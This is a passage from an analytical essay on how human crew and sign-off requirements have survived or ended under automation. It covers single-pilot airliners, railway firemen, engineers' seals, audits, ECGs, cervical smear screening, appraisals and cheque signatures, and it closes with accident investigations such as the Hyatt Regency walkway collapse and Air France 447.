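- **Toilet breaks.** The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between breaks, which is less than the planned rest period.

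In one more favourable result, crews whose rest had been cut short handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. However, the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and only a few crews took part.

A companion study of flights with one pilot from takeoff to landing, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American figures for 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of an incapacitated pilot, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on single-pilot flights. Milder impairment seems much more common. Pilots in the survey noticed "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, although the survey did not define the term and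 the answers probably include tiredness.

To survive the loss of its only pilot, an airliner would have to pick an airport, fly there and land by itself. It would then need the pilot mainly for unforeseen decisions, and the pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. The engineering needed to remove the second pilot is therefore close to that needed to remove both.

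EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This leaves open whether flying the cruise alone is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could test whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. The 1981 task force also lacked proof that the smaller crew was equally safe, but it could draw on years of airline flights with two people. There is no comparable record of large airliners flying with one. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights first. Those flights could show whether an incapacitation detector works, but they would provide less evidence of how a pilot copes alone.

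The financial pressure for change may also be weaker than it looks. The plan aims to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now often carry extra pilots so that each can rest. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that. Unions are also organising against the change. The International Transport Workers' Federation has joined a campaign called Safety Starts with 2, according to its article *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

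Regulators have not moved towards single-pilot airliners since. EASA is working on specific requirements for AI systems in aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In the United States, the FAA has tightened the rules for some business jets. For 40 years, an exemption covering about 1,250 aircraft let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance" with its rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). By late October, the head of the FAA was backing a search for alternatives (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). A crew requirement can evidently return after decades for reasons unrelated to how well the machine performs.

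### The diesel fireman

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the fire and keep up the boiler pressure, but a diesel locomotive has no fire. In 1937, when American railways still had few diesels, they agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on every diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. The later 80,000-pound rule for aircraft also used weight to decide whether a crew needed another person.

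The concession cost little at first, but by 1960 diesels had replaced nearly all steam locomotives, and railways were paying firemen across the country. The union argued that a fireman kept a lookout on the far side of the cab, checked the engines, and could stop the train if the engineer fell ill. Firemen also learned the engineer's job by watching it. ALPA used very similar arguments for a third crew member in the cockpit.

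In 1959 the railways demanded an end to the fireman's post. A presidential commission agreed in 1962 that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen, but the unions rejected its report. With a national strike approaching, Congress imposed binding arbitration in August 1963. The arbitrators' award that November allowed railways to eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, mostly by not replacing firemen who left. Firemen with ten years' service could stay until they retired or won promotion. Those with two to ten years kept their jobs unless the railway offered them a comparable one, and only the newest could be dismissed, with severance pay.

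State full-crew laws, which fixed the size of train crews, could require a railway to keep a fireman even when the federal arbitration award allowed it to drop him. Arkansas had required a crew of six, including a fireman, on many freight trains since 1907. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the award had not overridden such laws. In 1968 it upheld the Arkansas laws, leaving legislators to judge whether the extra safety was worth the cost.

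The award ran for only two years, and the dispute resumed when it expired. In 1972, thirty-five years after the original agreement, the railways and the union settled. They agreed to phase out the remaining firemen's posts in freight service by attrition and to use the position to train future engineers.

### The two-person train crew

In the following decades, railways and unions negotiated away most of the brakemen too, which left an engineer and a conductor on a typical freight train. Union contracts and some state laws protected the second person, but there was no general federal minimum. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed one in 2016, after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. It dropped the proposal in 2019, saying the evidence did not justify a rule, but adopted one in April 2024. The rule requires at least two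 crew members on most trains, though railways can apply to use one.

On American railways, the crew mandate came after the automation. Since the end of 2020, railways have had to use positive train control on their main passenger routes and many freight lines. The system brakes a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. It does not do some of the conductor's tasks, such as inspecting a stopped train or dealing with a blocked crossing.

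The rail industry challenged the rule in court, but a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld it by mid-August 2026, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The panel found that the FRA had reasonably justified the rule on safety grounds. This is weaker than finding that a second person prevents accidents, and the FRA's change of mind between 2019 and 2024 suggests that the evidence can support either policy.

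### What ended each post

| Post | Time from when the machine could do without it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator and navigator on ocean flights | Short, varying by route | New equipment |
| Third crew member on United's 737s | 13 years | A new union agreement, in the year of the task force's verdict |
| Fireman on freight diesels | About 35 years | Arbitration, job protection and attrition |
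| Second pilot on large airliners | About 60 years so far, counting from automatic landing | Still required |
| Second person on US freight trains | Disputed | Still required |

Redesigning an aircraft or locomotive to work without a crew member was enough to end that person's post only where nobody could insist on keeping it. The 737 did not need a flight engineer and diesel locomotives never needed a stoker, yet both carried an extra person for years. Redesign did make posts easier to remove. Airlines could phase out flight engineers by buying aircraft without the engineer's panel and letting the older ones wear out, rather than rebuilding old cockpits.

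The 1962 railway commission and the 1981 task force were both neutral inquiries, and both decided against the extra crew member, but only the task force came close to settling its dispute. ALPA's leaders accepted its decision, whereas the railway unions had rejected the commission's, probably partly because railway workers stood to lose more. At many airlines the third seat was by then the first step towards becoming a captain, so a pilot who lost it could hope for another seat. A fireman could become an engineer, but railway employment was shrinking and there were far more firemen than openings.

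Compensation and attrition eventually made the loss of firemen's jobs acceptable, but they also delayed it. Under the 1963 award, a fireman of 30 with ten years' service could in principle have stayed for another 35 years. From then on, how long the post lasted depended on the firemen's ages rather than on whether the locomotive needed a fireman.

These cases are evidence against the idea that a requirement will end soon because it is expensive. Railways paid full wages to firemen for decades because they could not abolish the post without the union's consent or an act of Congress. The prediction that trains would lose their crews before aircraft has been more accurate. The mining company Rio Tinto has run crewless iron-ore trains on its private railway in Western Australia since 2018, while no airline carries passengers without a pilot. But most freight trains in the United States must still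 carry two people, even though they can stop just as safely as those in Australia.

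## How signature requirements changed in engineering, auditing, banking and medicine

Signature requirements have mostly outlasted requirements for crew posts, which is what we would expect if cost decided which ones survive, because signatures are cheaper. Of the six American signature requirements below, three remain, two have been narrowed, and one no longer exists.

| Requirement | Basis | What machines took over | Fate |
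|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal on plans | State licensing laws, from 1907 | Calculation, drafting, now some design | Kept |
| Auditor's opinion on company accounts | Securities laws of 1933 and 1934 | Bookkeeping and searching ledgers | Kept |
| Physician's reading of an ECG | Mainly payment rules, from 1966 | Measurement and provisional diagnosis | Kept |
| Human reading of cervical smears | Federal laboratory law of 1988 | First screening of the slide | Narrowed from 1998 |
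| Appraisal of mortgaged property | Federal banking law of 1989 | Estimating the value | Narrowed from 1994 |
| Bank's check of cheque signatures | Court decisions on liability | Sorting and paying cheques | Dropped from 1990 |

### The engineer's seal

American engineering licensing began in Wyoming, where anyone could draw the survey maps required with an application for irrigation water. The state engineer, Clarence Johnston, found most of these maps inaccurate, according to Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*. In 1907 the legislature passed his bill to register engineers and surveyors. The American Society of Civil Engineers preferred self-regulation and helped defeat licensing bills in four states between 1909 and 1911. By 1950 every state had a licensing law, according to NSPE's *Professional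 Regulation*. Wyoming still requires an engineer in responsible charge to sign and seal final plans, under the Wyoming Legislature's *Practice of Professional Engineering and Professional Land Surveying*.

Most American engineers never need a seal, and only about 28 percent hold a licence. In 1940 industrial companies began asking for exemptions for their own employees instead of fighting the licensing laws outright. In January 2023 Swenty and Swenty counted 49 distinct exemptions across the states, averaging almost 14 per state. Manufacturing engineers were exempt in 38 states and engineers at private utilities in 32.

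Defenders of the manufacturing exemption argue that manufacturers are already liable for defective products. This fits the theory that sign-off rules exist to give injured people someone to blame, since a state has less need for a named engineer when a large manufacturer is liable. A building's owner, by contrast, may have nobody to sue except the firm that designed it. States can also narrow their exemptions, as Massachusetts did when it ended its exemption for gas work after a pipeline explosion in 2018.

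Where engineers must seal their work, the requirement has survived about 60 years of computer calculation. The profession preserved it by treating each new machine as the engineer's tool. In 1990 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers decided that an engineer could ethically seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design if the engineer had prepared them or had directed and controlled the people who did. The board expected AI to come next and worried that engineers would substitute software for judgement.

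The same board has since considered AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the hypothetical case, an experienced engineer uses AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans. The board ruled that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the plans. It accepted the engineer's checking of the report but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations.

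The ruling is not entirely consistent. It quotes the society's position against relying on after-the-fact review, yet the engineer checked the report after the software had written it. The board could reply that the engineer had chosen the data and refined the prompts. If that is enough involvement, responsible charge over AI work may require only careful instructions and then a careful review.

Engineering firms now use AI tools to develop designs, compare alternatives and prepare documents, according to *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the firms' trade association. Licensing boards have responded by restating the engineer's duty. In 2025, the council of American boards adopted the position that engineers must independently check AI outputs before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent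 this position to licensees in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that the state had not adopted it as law. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, welcomes suitable tools in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI* (2026) but holds engineers fully responsible for the outcome.

North Carolina has the strictest requirement. Its licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Taken literally, this limits AI to designs the engineer could have produced without it. It would also preserve the skills Bainbridge expected people to lose when they only monitor a machine. But it requires only that engineers be able to redo a calculation, not that they redo it, and the board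 will seldom learn which engineers can.

The state puts the burden of proof on the signer. Tripp explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (2024) that engineers must keep calculations, drawings and other records to show that they were in charge. He reprints a ten-question test. Two of the questions are whether the engineer spent enough time on the work to understand its details and whether the engineer trained the people who did it. An engineer who uses a commercial AI model can spend enough time on the work but can hardly claim to have trained the model. The test sets no minimum number of hours, so a firm that produces ten times as many designs could keep the same number of signers and still claim to comply.

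### The audit opinion

In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress required companies offering new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require audited annual reports as well. Legislators had considered giving the work to government auditors. Arthur Carter, testifying for the accounting profession, told a senator who asked about oversight of auditors that their own conscience would be the check on their work.

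Computers later took over the bookkeeping without threatening the audit opinion, because the law required an outsider to vouch for the company's books, not to keep them. The 1933 Act also made auditors liable to investors for misstatements in the accounts they certified for an offering, unless they could show they had investigated with reasonable care. Better accounting software does not give investors an independent party to sue, and thousands of shareholders cannot easily agree to waive the audit and accept the risk themselves.

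The number of required signatures grew after automation. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. The Act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and required auditors to give a second attestation, on the company's internal financial controls.

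This second attestation proved easier to cut back than the first. Smaller companies complained about its cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted most of those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years in 2012, and the SEC exempted many companies with revenue below $100 million in 2020. All of them still needed an opinion on their accounts. Britain has gone further for private companies, which usually have few outside shareholders. In 1994 it exempted those with turnover of up to £90,000 from audit, and by 2025 it had raised the limit to £15 million.

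In 2024 the PCAOB amended its US auditing standards to address auditors' use of software to analyse a company's electronic records. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors can use such software to check every transaction and flag unusual ones. They must then investigate whether the flagged items point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls, and evaluate whether the electronic data are reliable. Another standard adopted that year spells out the lead partner's duty to supervise and review the work. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits, which gives it some evidence of whether partners fulfil this duty.

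Software could replace sampling in auditing by checking every transaction, without ending the requirement for an auditor's signature. Auditors would still need judgement, since a tool may flag thousands of harmless entries. Instead of choosing a sample, they would decide which alerts to pursue, and a rushed auditor can dismiss alerts as easily as approve entries.

### The physician's reading of an ECG

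Payment rules, hospital policies and professional standards require physicians to sign ECGs, though no general federal law requires a signature on every one. Medicare has paid for physicians' services since 1966, and its billing codes separate recording an ECG from interpreting it. A clinic can bill for the recording without a physician's reading, but it can bill the interpretation fee, usually less than $10, only if a physician writes an interpretation. In 2007 the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies recommended that a physician review every computer-generated report.

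Medicare pays separately for interpreting an EKG but not for reviewing one, so a note reading "EKG-normal" does not qualify. Priority Health rejects such notes for much the same reason. If an emergency physician and a cardiologist both read the same EKG, Medicare generally pays only one of them, preferring the reading that guided the patient's treatment. A cardiologist who rereads the EKG the next morning may catch a mistake, but the hospital usually has to arrange this without a second fee.

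The fee for each reading helps sustain the requirement but does little to ensure that the physician reads carefully. At $8 per report, a physician who reads 60 traces an hour brings in $480 an hour, while one who spends six minutes on each brings in $80. Medicare can ask for a proper written report, but it cannot easily tell from the report how long the physician looked at the trace.

In a 1990 budget law, Congress ended Medicare's separate payment for ECG readings that accompanied an office visit or consultation, on the principle that the visit fee covered them. The change took effect in 1992. Physicians objected, and a 1993 law restored the payment from 1994. Physicians had an obvious financial interest in this, but decades later those at Cedars-Sinai still changed computer reports at a high rate, which suggests that many of these readings were more than a formality.

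The requirement for a physician to sign ECGs is much weaker outside the billing system. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an ECG app for the Apple Watch that tells the wearer directly whether a recording shows signs of atrial fibrillation. The app carries a warning that it does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but no physician has to approve the result before the wearer sees it. Regulators have also let software read some medical images on its own. Physicians thus still sign ECGs mainly where a hospital needs a final record or an insurer is paying for a medical opinion.

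### Cervical smears

For cervical smears, the FDA let a machine issue some final results almost as soon as one could do the job. A smear slide may hold tens of thousands of cells, of which only a few are abnormal, and a trained screener has to search it under a microscope. Newspaper reports in 1987 described laboratories that paid screeners by the slide and missed cancers as a result. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Under the resulting rules, a screener may examine at most 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours:

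8 × 60 / 100 = 4.8 minutes per slide.

A second person must also recheck at least 10 percent of the slides that the screener called normal, and a pathologist must review any slides that look abnormal. These rules both limit the pace of screening and require a sample to be rechecked, which the engineering and ECG rules do not.

Engineers had been trying to automate the reading of Pap smears since the 1950s. The FDA approved a system called AutoPap in 1995 for rechecking slides that people had already passed, and in 1998 for initial screening. The machine scored each slide and could release up to 25 percent as normal with "no further review", but people had to examine the rest. In a trial of about 25,000 slides, laboratories caught a larger share of abnormal slides with the machine's help than with ordinary screening.

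AutoPap could clear a patient without human review, but a person had to confirm any abnormality because a false alarm could lead to a biopsy. Clearing patients was the most common decision, but it also risked the more dangerous error, since nobody would look again at a cancer the machine had missed. The FDA accepted this risk because AutoPap cleared only the slides least likely to contain cancer.

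Most later systems still had a person review every slide but gave that person less to examine. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, directs the screener to 22 small areas and requires a full examination only if something there looks wrong. Federal guidance counts each slide read this way as half a slide, so a screener may read up to 200 a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Human papillomavirus (HPV) tests have reduced the work further. The FDA approved one in 2014 as a first test for cervical cancer risk, and women who test negative do not need a smear.

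### Property appraisals

The appraisal requirement came from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American lenders failed, some after lending against inflated property values. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 required a written appraisal by a state-licensed or certified appraiser for many property loans from regulated lenders. It also let the banking agencies exempt loans below a size they set.

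In 1994 the agencies set the limit at $250,000 for most loans. They raised it to $500,000 for commercial property in 2018 and to $400,000 for homes in 2019. They estimated that the 2019 change would increase the exempt share of home loans subject to their rule from 56 to 72 percent. For loans below the limit, a lender still needs an evaluation, a simpler estimate of value that does not require a licensed appraiser and can draw on a computer model.

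The 2019 increase left the limit slightly lower in real terms than in 1994, when $250,000 was worth about $430,000 in 2019 dollars. When a limit is fixed in dollars, rising prices bring more loans under the human requirement each year, even as the models improve.

Most American home loans fall outside this rule because the lender sells them to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, or obtains federal insurance for them. Fannie and Freddie set their own appraisal requirements. In late 2016 they began to waive the appraisal on a growing range of loans when their models supported the stated value. The share of their loans with a waiver was below a tenth in 2018, reached nearly half in early 2021, and fell to about one in eight by 2023. It fell mostly because higher interest rates ended a boom in refinancing, and refinanced loans had been the most likely to qualify.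 The companies had not lost confidence in their models. In 2025 they extended waivers to home buyers borrowing up to 90 percent of the price, up from 80 percent.

Appraisers opposed these changes but, unlike the railway firemen, could not stop them. Fannie and Freddie guarantee the loans, and when they waive an appraisal they also release the lender from responsibility for the property's value. They would therefore lose money from a bad valuation, and they decide whether to pay a person to check it. Their decisions still depend on earlier human work, because the models use millions of past appraisals and a waiver has usually required a previous appraisal of the same home. If waivers became nearly universal, few new appraisals would be produced for either purpose.

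Since October 2025, federal rules have also required lenders to have quality controls for the models they use to value homes, including tests on random samples, so part of the human check has moved from individual homes to the models.

### Cheque signatures

Banks stopped examining signatures on cheques even though their machines could not do it for them. An English court held in 1762 that anyone who pays a bill must know the handwriting of the person who drew it, and American courts applied the same principle to banks. A bank that paid a forged cheque normally had to bear the loss, so it had good reason to have clerks compare signatures. From about 1960, machines could sort and pay cheques in bulk by reading numbers printed in magnetic ink, without checking the signatures.

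A Chicago-area dispute shows what banks did next. Between December 1983 and June 1984, the bookkeeper of the Wilder Binding Company forged an executive's signature on 42 cheques, all for less than $1,000, and took $25,254.78. The records are in the Supreme Court of Illinois' *Wilder Binding Company v. Oak Park Trust and Savings Bank* (1990). The bank handled 8,000 to 11,000 cheques a day. At least five full-time employees checked the signatures on the 650 to 750 that were for $1,000 or more, and the machine paid the rest automatically. Taking the middle of each range:

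- share of cheques examined = 700 / 9,500, or about 7 percent;
- full-time staff needed to examine them all at the same pace = 5 × 9,500 / 700, or about 68.

Wilder sued for the $19,630 that the bank had not refunded. Under the law at the time, a customer who failed to check bank statements could lose the right to a refund, but could still recover the full amount by showing that the bank had not used "ordinary care". In *Wilder Binding Co. v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* (1988), the Appellate Court of Illinois ruled for the company. It held that a bank with no method of detecting forged signatures on smaller cheques lacked ordinary care, however common the practice. A bank could examine every cheque, examine a random selection, or pay automatically and absorb the occasional forgery, but it could not save the cost of checking and pass the losses to its customers. An Oregon court had reached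 the same conclusion in 1984 about a bank that did not examine cheques below $5,000.

Other courts were more sympathetic to the banks. In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit found that the bank's detection system, which was common to most American banks, met the standard. In February 1990 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the Wilder ruling and sent the case back for a trial on whether the bank had followed general banking practice. One judge dissented, objecting that an industry should not be able to set the standard that shields it from liability.

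Later that year, the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt for business transactions, settled the matter largely in the banks' favour. The National Consumer Law Center's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019) reprints the new definition of ordinary care. Under it, a bank that processes cheques automatically does not have to examine them if it follows its own procedures and these "do not vary unreasonably from general banking usage". Customers can still try to prove that the procedures are unreasonable or unfair. States adopted the revision over the following years, though New York had not done so by 2012, according to the guide on BankersOnline.

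The bank still starts out bearing the loss from a forgery, because it had no authority to pay the cheque. The official comments, also reprinted by NCLC (2019), explain how the loss can then move to the customer:

1. The customer must promptly examine the statement and report any forgery that a reasonable person would have noticed. If the customer fails to do so and the delay costs the bank money, the customer cannot recover that cheque.
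2. If the same person forges more cheques, the customer bears the later ones once a reasonable time to report the first has passed, up to 30 days, and until the bank receives a warning. The earlier limit was 14 days.
3. If the bank's lack of ordinary care contributed substantially to the loss, the two share it according to fault. Before 1990 the bank would have borne all of it.
4. After a year without a report, the customer can recover nothing.

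Under the new definition, a bank's failure to look at a signature no longer counts as carelessness in itself, so at the third step a customer who missed the forgeries usually cannot make the bank share the loss. Wilder received its statements every month, but the employee who reviewed them was the forger. If these rules had applied, the bank would probably have borne the losses from the first weeks of forgeries, and Wilder most of the rest.

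The duty to check for forged cheques thus passed from bank clerks to customers, who may not get the cheques back because banks no longer have to return them. A statement that gives each cheque's number, amount and date is enough, because a computer can supply these without anyone examining the cheque. Customers who record every cheque they write can find a forgery by comparing the statement with their records, but those who don't may miss it. The drafters accepted this risk to make the system cheaper for everyone, but they made an exception for forgeries that a customer could not reasonably have discovered from the statement.

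The requirement that banks check cheque signatures lasted about 30 years after magnetic ink arrived. Under the stricter definition, which counts only from when machines could do the task, its lifespan had not begun, because the machines of 1990 could not compare signatures. Banks had calculated that occasional forgeries cost less than the clerks, and they stopped examining most cheques before the law allowed it everywhere. A requirement can therefore end without a machine taking over the task, if the people who pay for it can accept the errors or make someone else pay for them.

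### New human-review laws

While Utah piloted an AI system that renewed some prescriptions, other states were adding requirements for human involvement. Khan reports that Virginia passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without some human involvement. A Kentucky law from the same year makes human review of public agencies' algorithmic decisions depend on the risk and type of use. In healthcare, Texas went further and prohibited using algorithms to deny benefits. Rhode Island passed a law in 2026 that lets AI support mental-health care but not replace the therapist.

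These laws respond to automation that employers and insurers have already introduced or are about to introduce, much as the federal two-person crew rule followed automatic train braking. The older laws had other aims. Wyoming wanted to keep unqualified people from drawing maps, and Congress wanted to stop companies from misleading investors. Unions have backed many of the new proposals, but so have professional associations and consumer groups, and Khan notes that many of the bills did not come directly from organised labour.

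Washington's physician-review law covers only denials of healthcare benefits, so an insurer can let software approve claims by itself. AutoPap's approval divided the work similarly: the machine could clear a slide, but a person was needed for a bad result. A patient who loses a benefit knows about it and can appeal, but a woman whose cancer the machine missed would not find out until later. Requiring review only for denials reduces the number of cases, which should give each physician more time per case unless the insurer also cuts the number of physicians.

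Legislators have sometimes removed the provisions that would do most to preserve real checking. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have barred companies from using performance targets that push workers to accept an AI model's advice. The later version gives workers "unimpeded authority" to override the model but omits that ban. An early version of New York's 2025 law on AI in newsrooms would have given media workers the right to approve, deny or change AI-generated content, but the final version does not include that right. None of the laws in Khan's overview limits how many cases one reviewer may decide in a day, whereas the 1988 rules for cervical smears do.

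## What investigations found when signed-off work failed

A signature rarely shows what the signer looked at before signing. After a serious failure, investigators can demand the files and question the signer under oath. Disasters and lawsuits therefore provide much of the detailed evidence about what signers saw, what they could have stopped and who bore the consequences of their mistakes.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

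On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the lobby of the year-old Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The engineer who sealed the plans had approved drawings that other people prepared, which put him in the same position as someone who signs off on a machine's work, although investigators did not blame automation.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and both rested on steel beams. A vertical rod passed through each end of every beam, and a nut on the rod held the beam up from below. In the original drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through a fourth-floor beam to a second-floor beam. The upper part of the rod carried both walkways, but the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried only the fourth-floor walkway.

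Havens, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two shorter rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway. The nut under the fourth-floor beam now had to carry both walkways. It is as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's legs. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

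The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) describes how federal investigators tested replicas of the connection between beam and rod to find out how much load it could carry.

| Each fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod (as drawn) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Load it had to be designed for | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
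| Strength needed, with a safety factor of 1.67 | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Actual strength as a share of what it needed | 60 percent | 27 percent |

The original connection therefore fell well short of the building code, but it would still have held that evening. When the walkways fell, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 21.4 kips, of which 18.9 was the walkways' own weight. With the original continuous rods, no connection would have carried more than about 11.5 kips.

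The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's detailed drawings, known as shop drawings, as reviewed. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, said he had expected Havens, the fabricator, to design the connections. Havens thought Duncan had already designed them, and the state commission that heard the case agreed that his drawings gave that impression. Jack Gillum, the president of Duncan's firm, sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial connection or making sure that someone else had.

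The engineers had several chances to find the mistake. A technician at the firm asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, apparently without doing the necessary calculations. Then part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm extra to check the whole structure around the lobby. Gillum promised to "personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

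Gillum argued that he could not answer for the shop drawings because he had no authority over Havens' employees. This would be a good defence for a signer who had no power to stop the work, but Gillum's firm had to approve the shop drawings and could have rejected them. The Missouri Court of Appeals also pointed out that state law made an engineer who sealed any of the plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing. Missouri exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so if engineers could rely on them by custom, there might be no licensed person responsible for the connections.

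The licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations. The court struck out one finding, about Gillum's false assurances over the lobby check, because the board had never charged him with giving them.

### Sealing plans without supervising them

The court said that Duncan and Gillum could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. Licensing boards apply the same principle to "plan stamping", the sealing of plans that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised. A board doesn't have to show that the plans were defective, because the offence is breaking the rule on responsible charge. In Missouri, plan stamping was also a misdemeanour.

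Boards have a range of penalties. Florida's, for example, can reprimand an engineer, impose probation or a fine of up to $5,000 per count, and suspend or revoke the licence. But competent plans look much the same whether or not the engineer who sealed them was involved in the design, so boards depend heavily on complaints from building officials, clients and other engineers. An engineer who stamps sound plans for a fee therefore has a fair chance of never being investigated.

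### Monitoring and manual flying on two airliners

Flight recorders show what pilots did with the controls and what they said to each other. For Air France 447, they cover the 4 minutes 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting over the Atlantic and the impact. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that within the first minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally.

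The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. One took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. The other noticed the climb and told him to descend, but soon went back to working out which system had failed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it.

Part of the explanation is what the pilots could see and hear. The left display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right display for up to 61, and the pilots got no message that the speed sensors disagreed. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The monitoring pilot could not easily see how his colleague was moving the sidestick, the small lever that controls the aircraft. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go quiet while the aircraft was still stalling.

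Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. Bainbridge worried about skills fading, but these pilots had never learned this one. An airline could reasonably have thought they would seldom need it, since the autopilot normally flies the cruise. BEA recommended regular practice in flying by hand near the stall, including at high altitude.

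The investigators also looked at earlier flights on which an aircraft had lost its speed readings while cruising and landed safely. Those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Many of the Air France pilots' omissions were therefore typical. They seem to have differed from the other crews in their sustained nose-up input, which the investigators could not fully explain. Without the earlier flights for comparison, the investigators could easily have blamed the crash on mistakes that other crews had made and survived.

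Inspectors had little chance of noticing the weakness beforehand. The French authorities inspected an airline with 350,000 flights about 80 times a year, or once for every 4,400 flights. Crews knew what inspectors expected and generally did it.

The three pilots died in the crash and took much of the early public blame, which is why Elish uses the case to illustrate the moral crumple zone. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible". According to Airways, the court found that they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing of the speed sensors and inadequate pilot training.

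Airbus and Air France were each given the maximum fine of €225,000, which together comes to about €2,000 for each of the 228 people who died. Both said they would appeal (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). The conviction shows that blame can move from the operator to the organisation, but it took 17 years and did the companies little harm beyond damaging their reputations.

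In July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers. The pilot at the controls was new to the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The automatic throttle had gone into a mode in which it no longer adjusted the engines, so they stayed at idle.

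Slides from the NTSB investigation show that the crew's monitoring came late. At about 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute and did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable approach, but the crew did not make the callouts due at that height. The instructor said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots instead of the target 137. The displays had shown the correct speed throughout, and either pilot could have called off the landing while there was still time.

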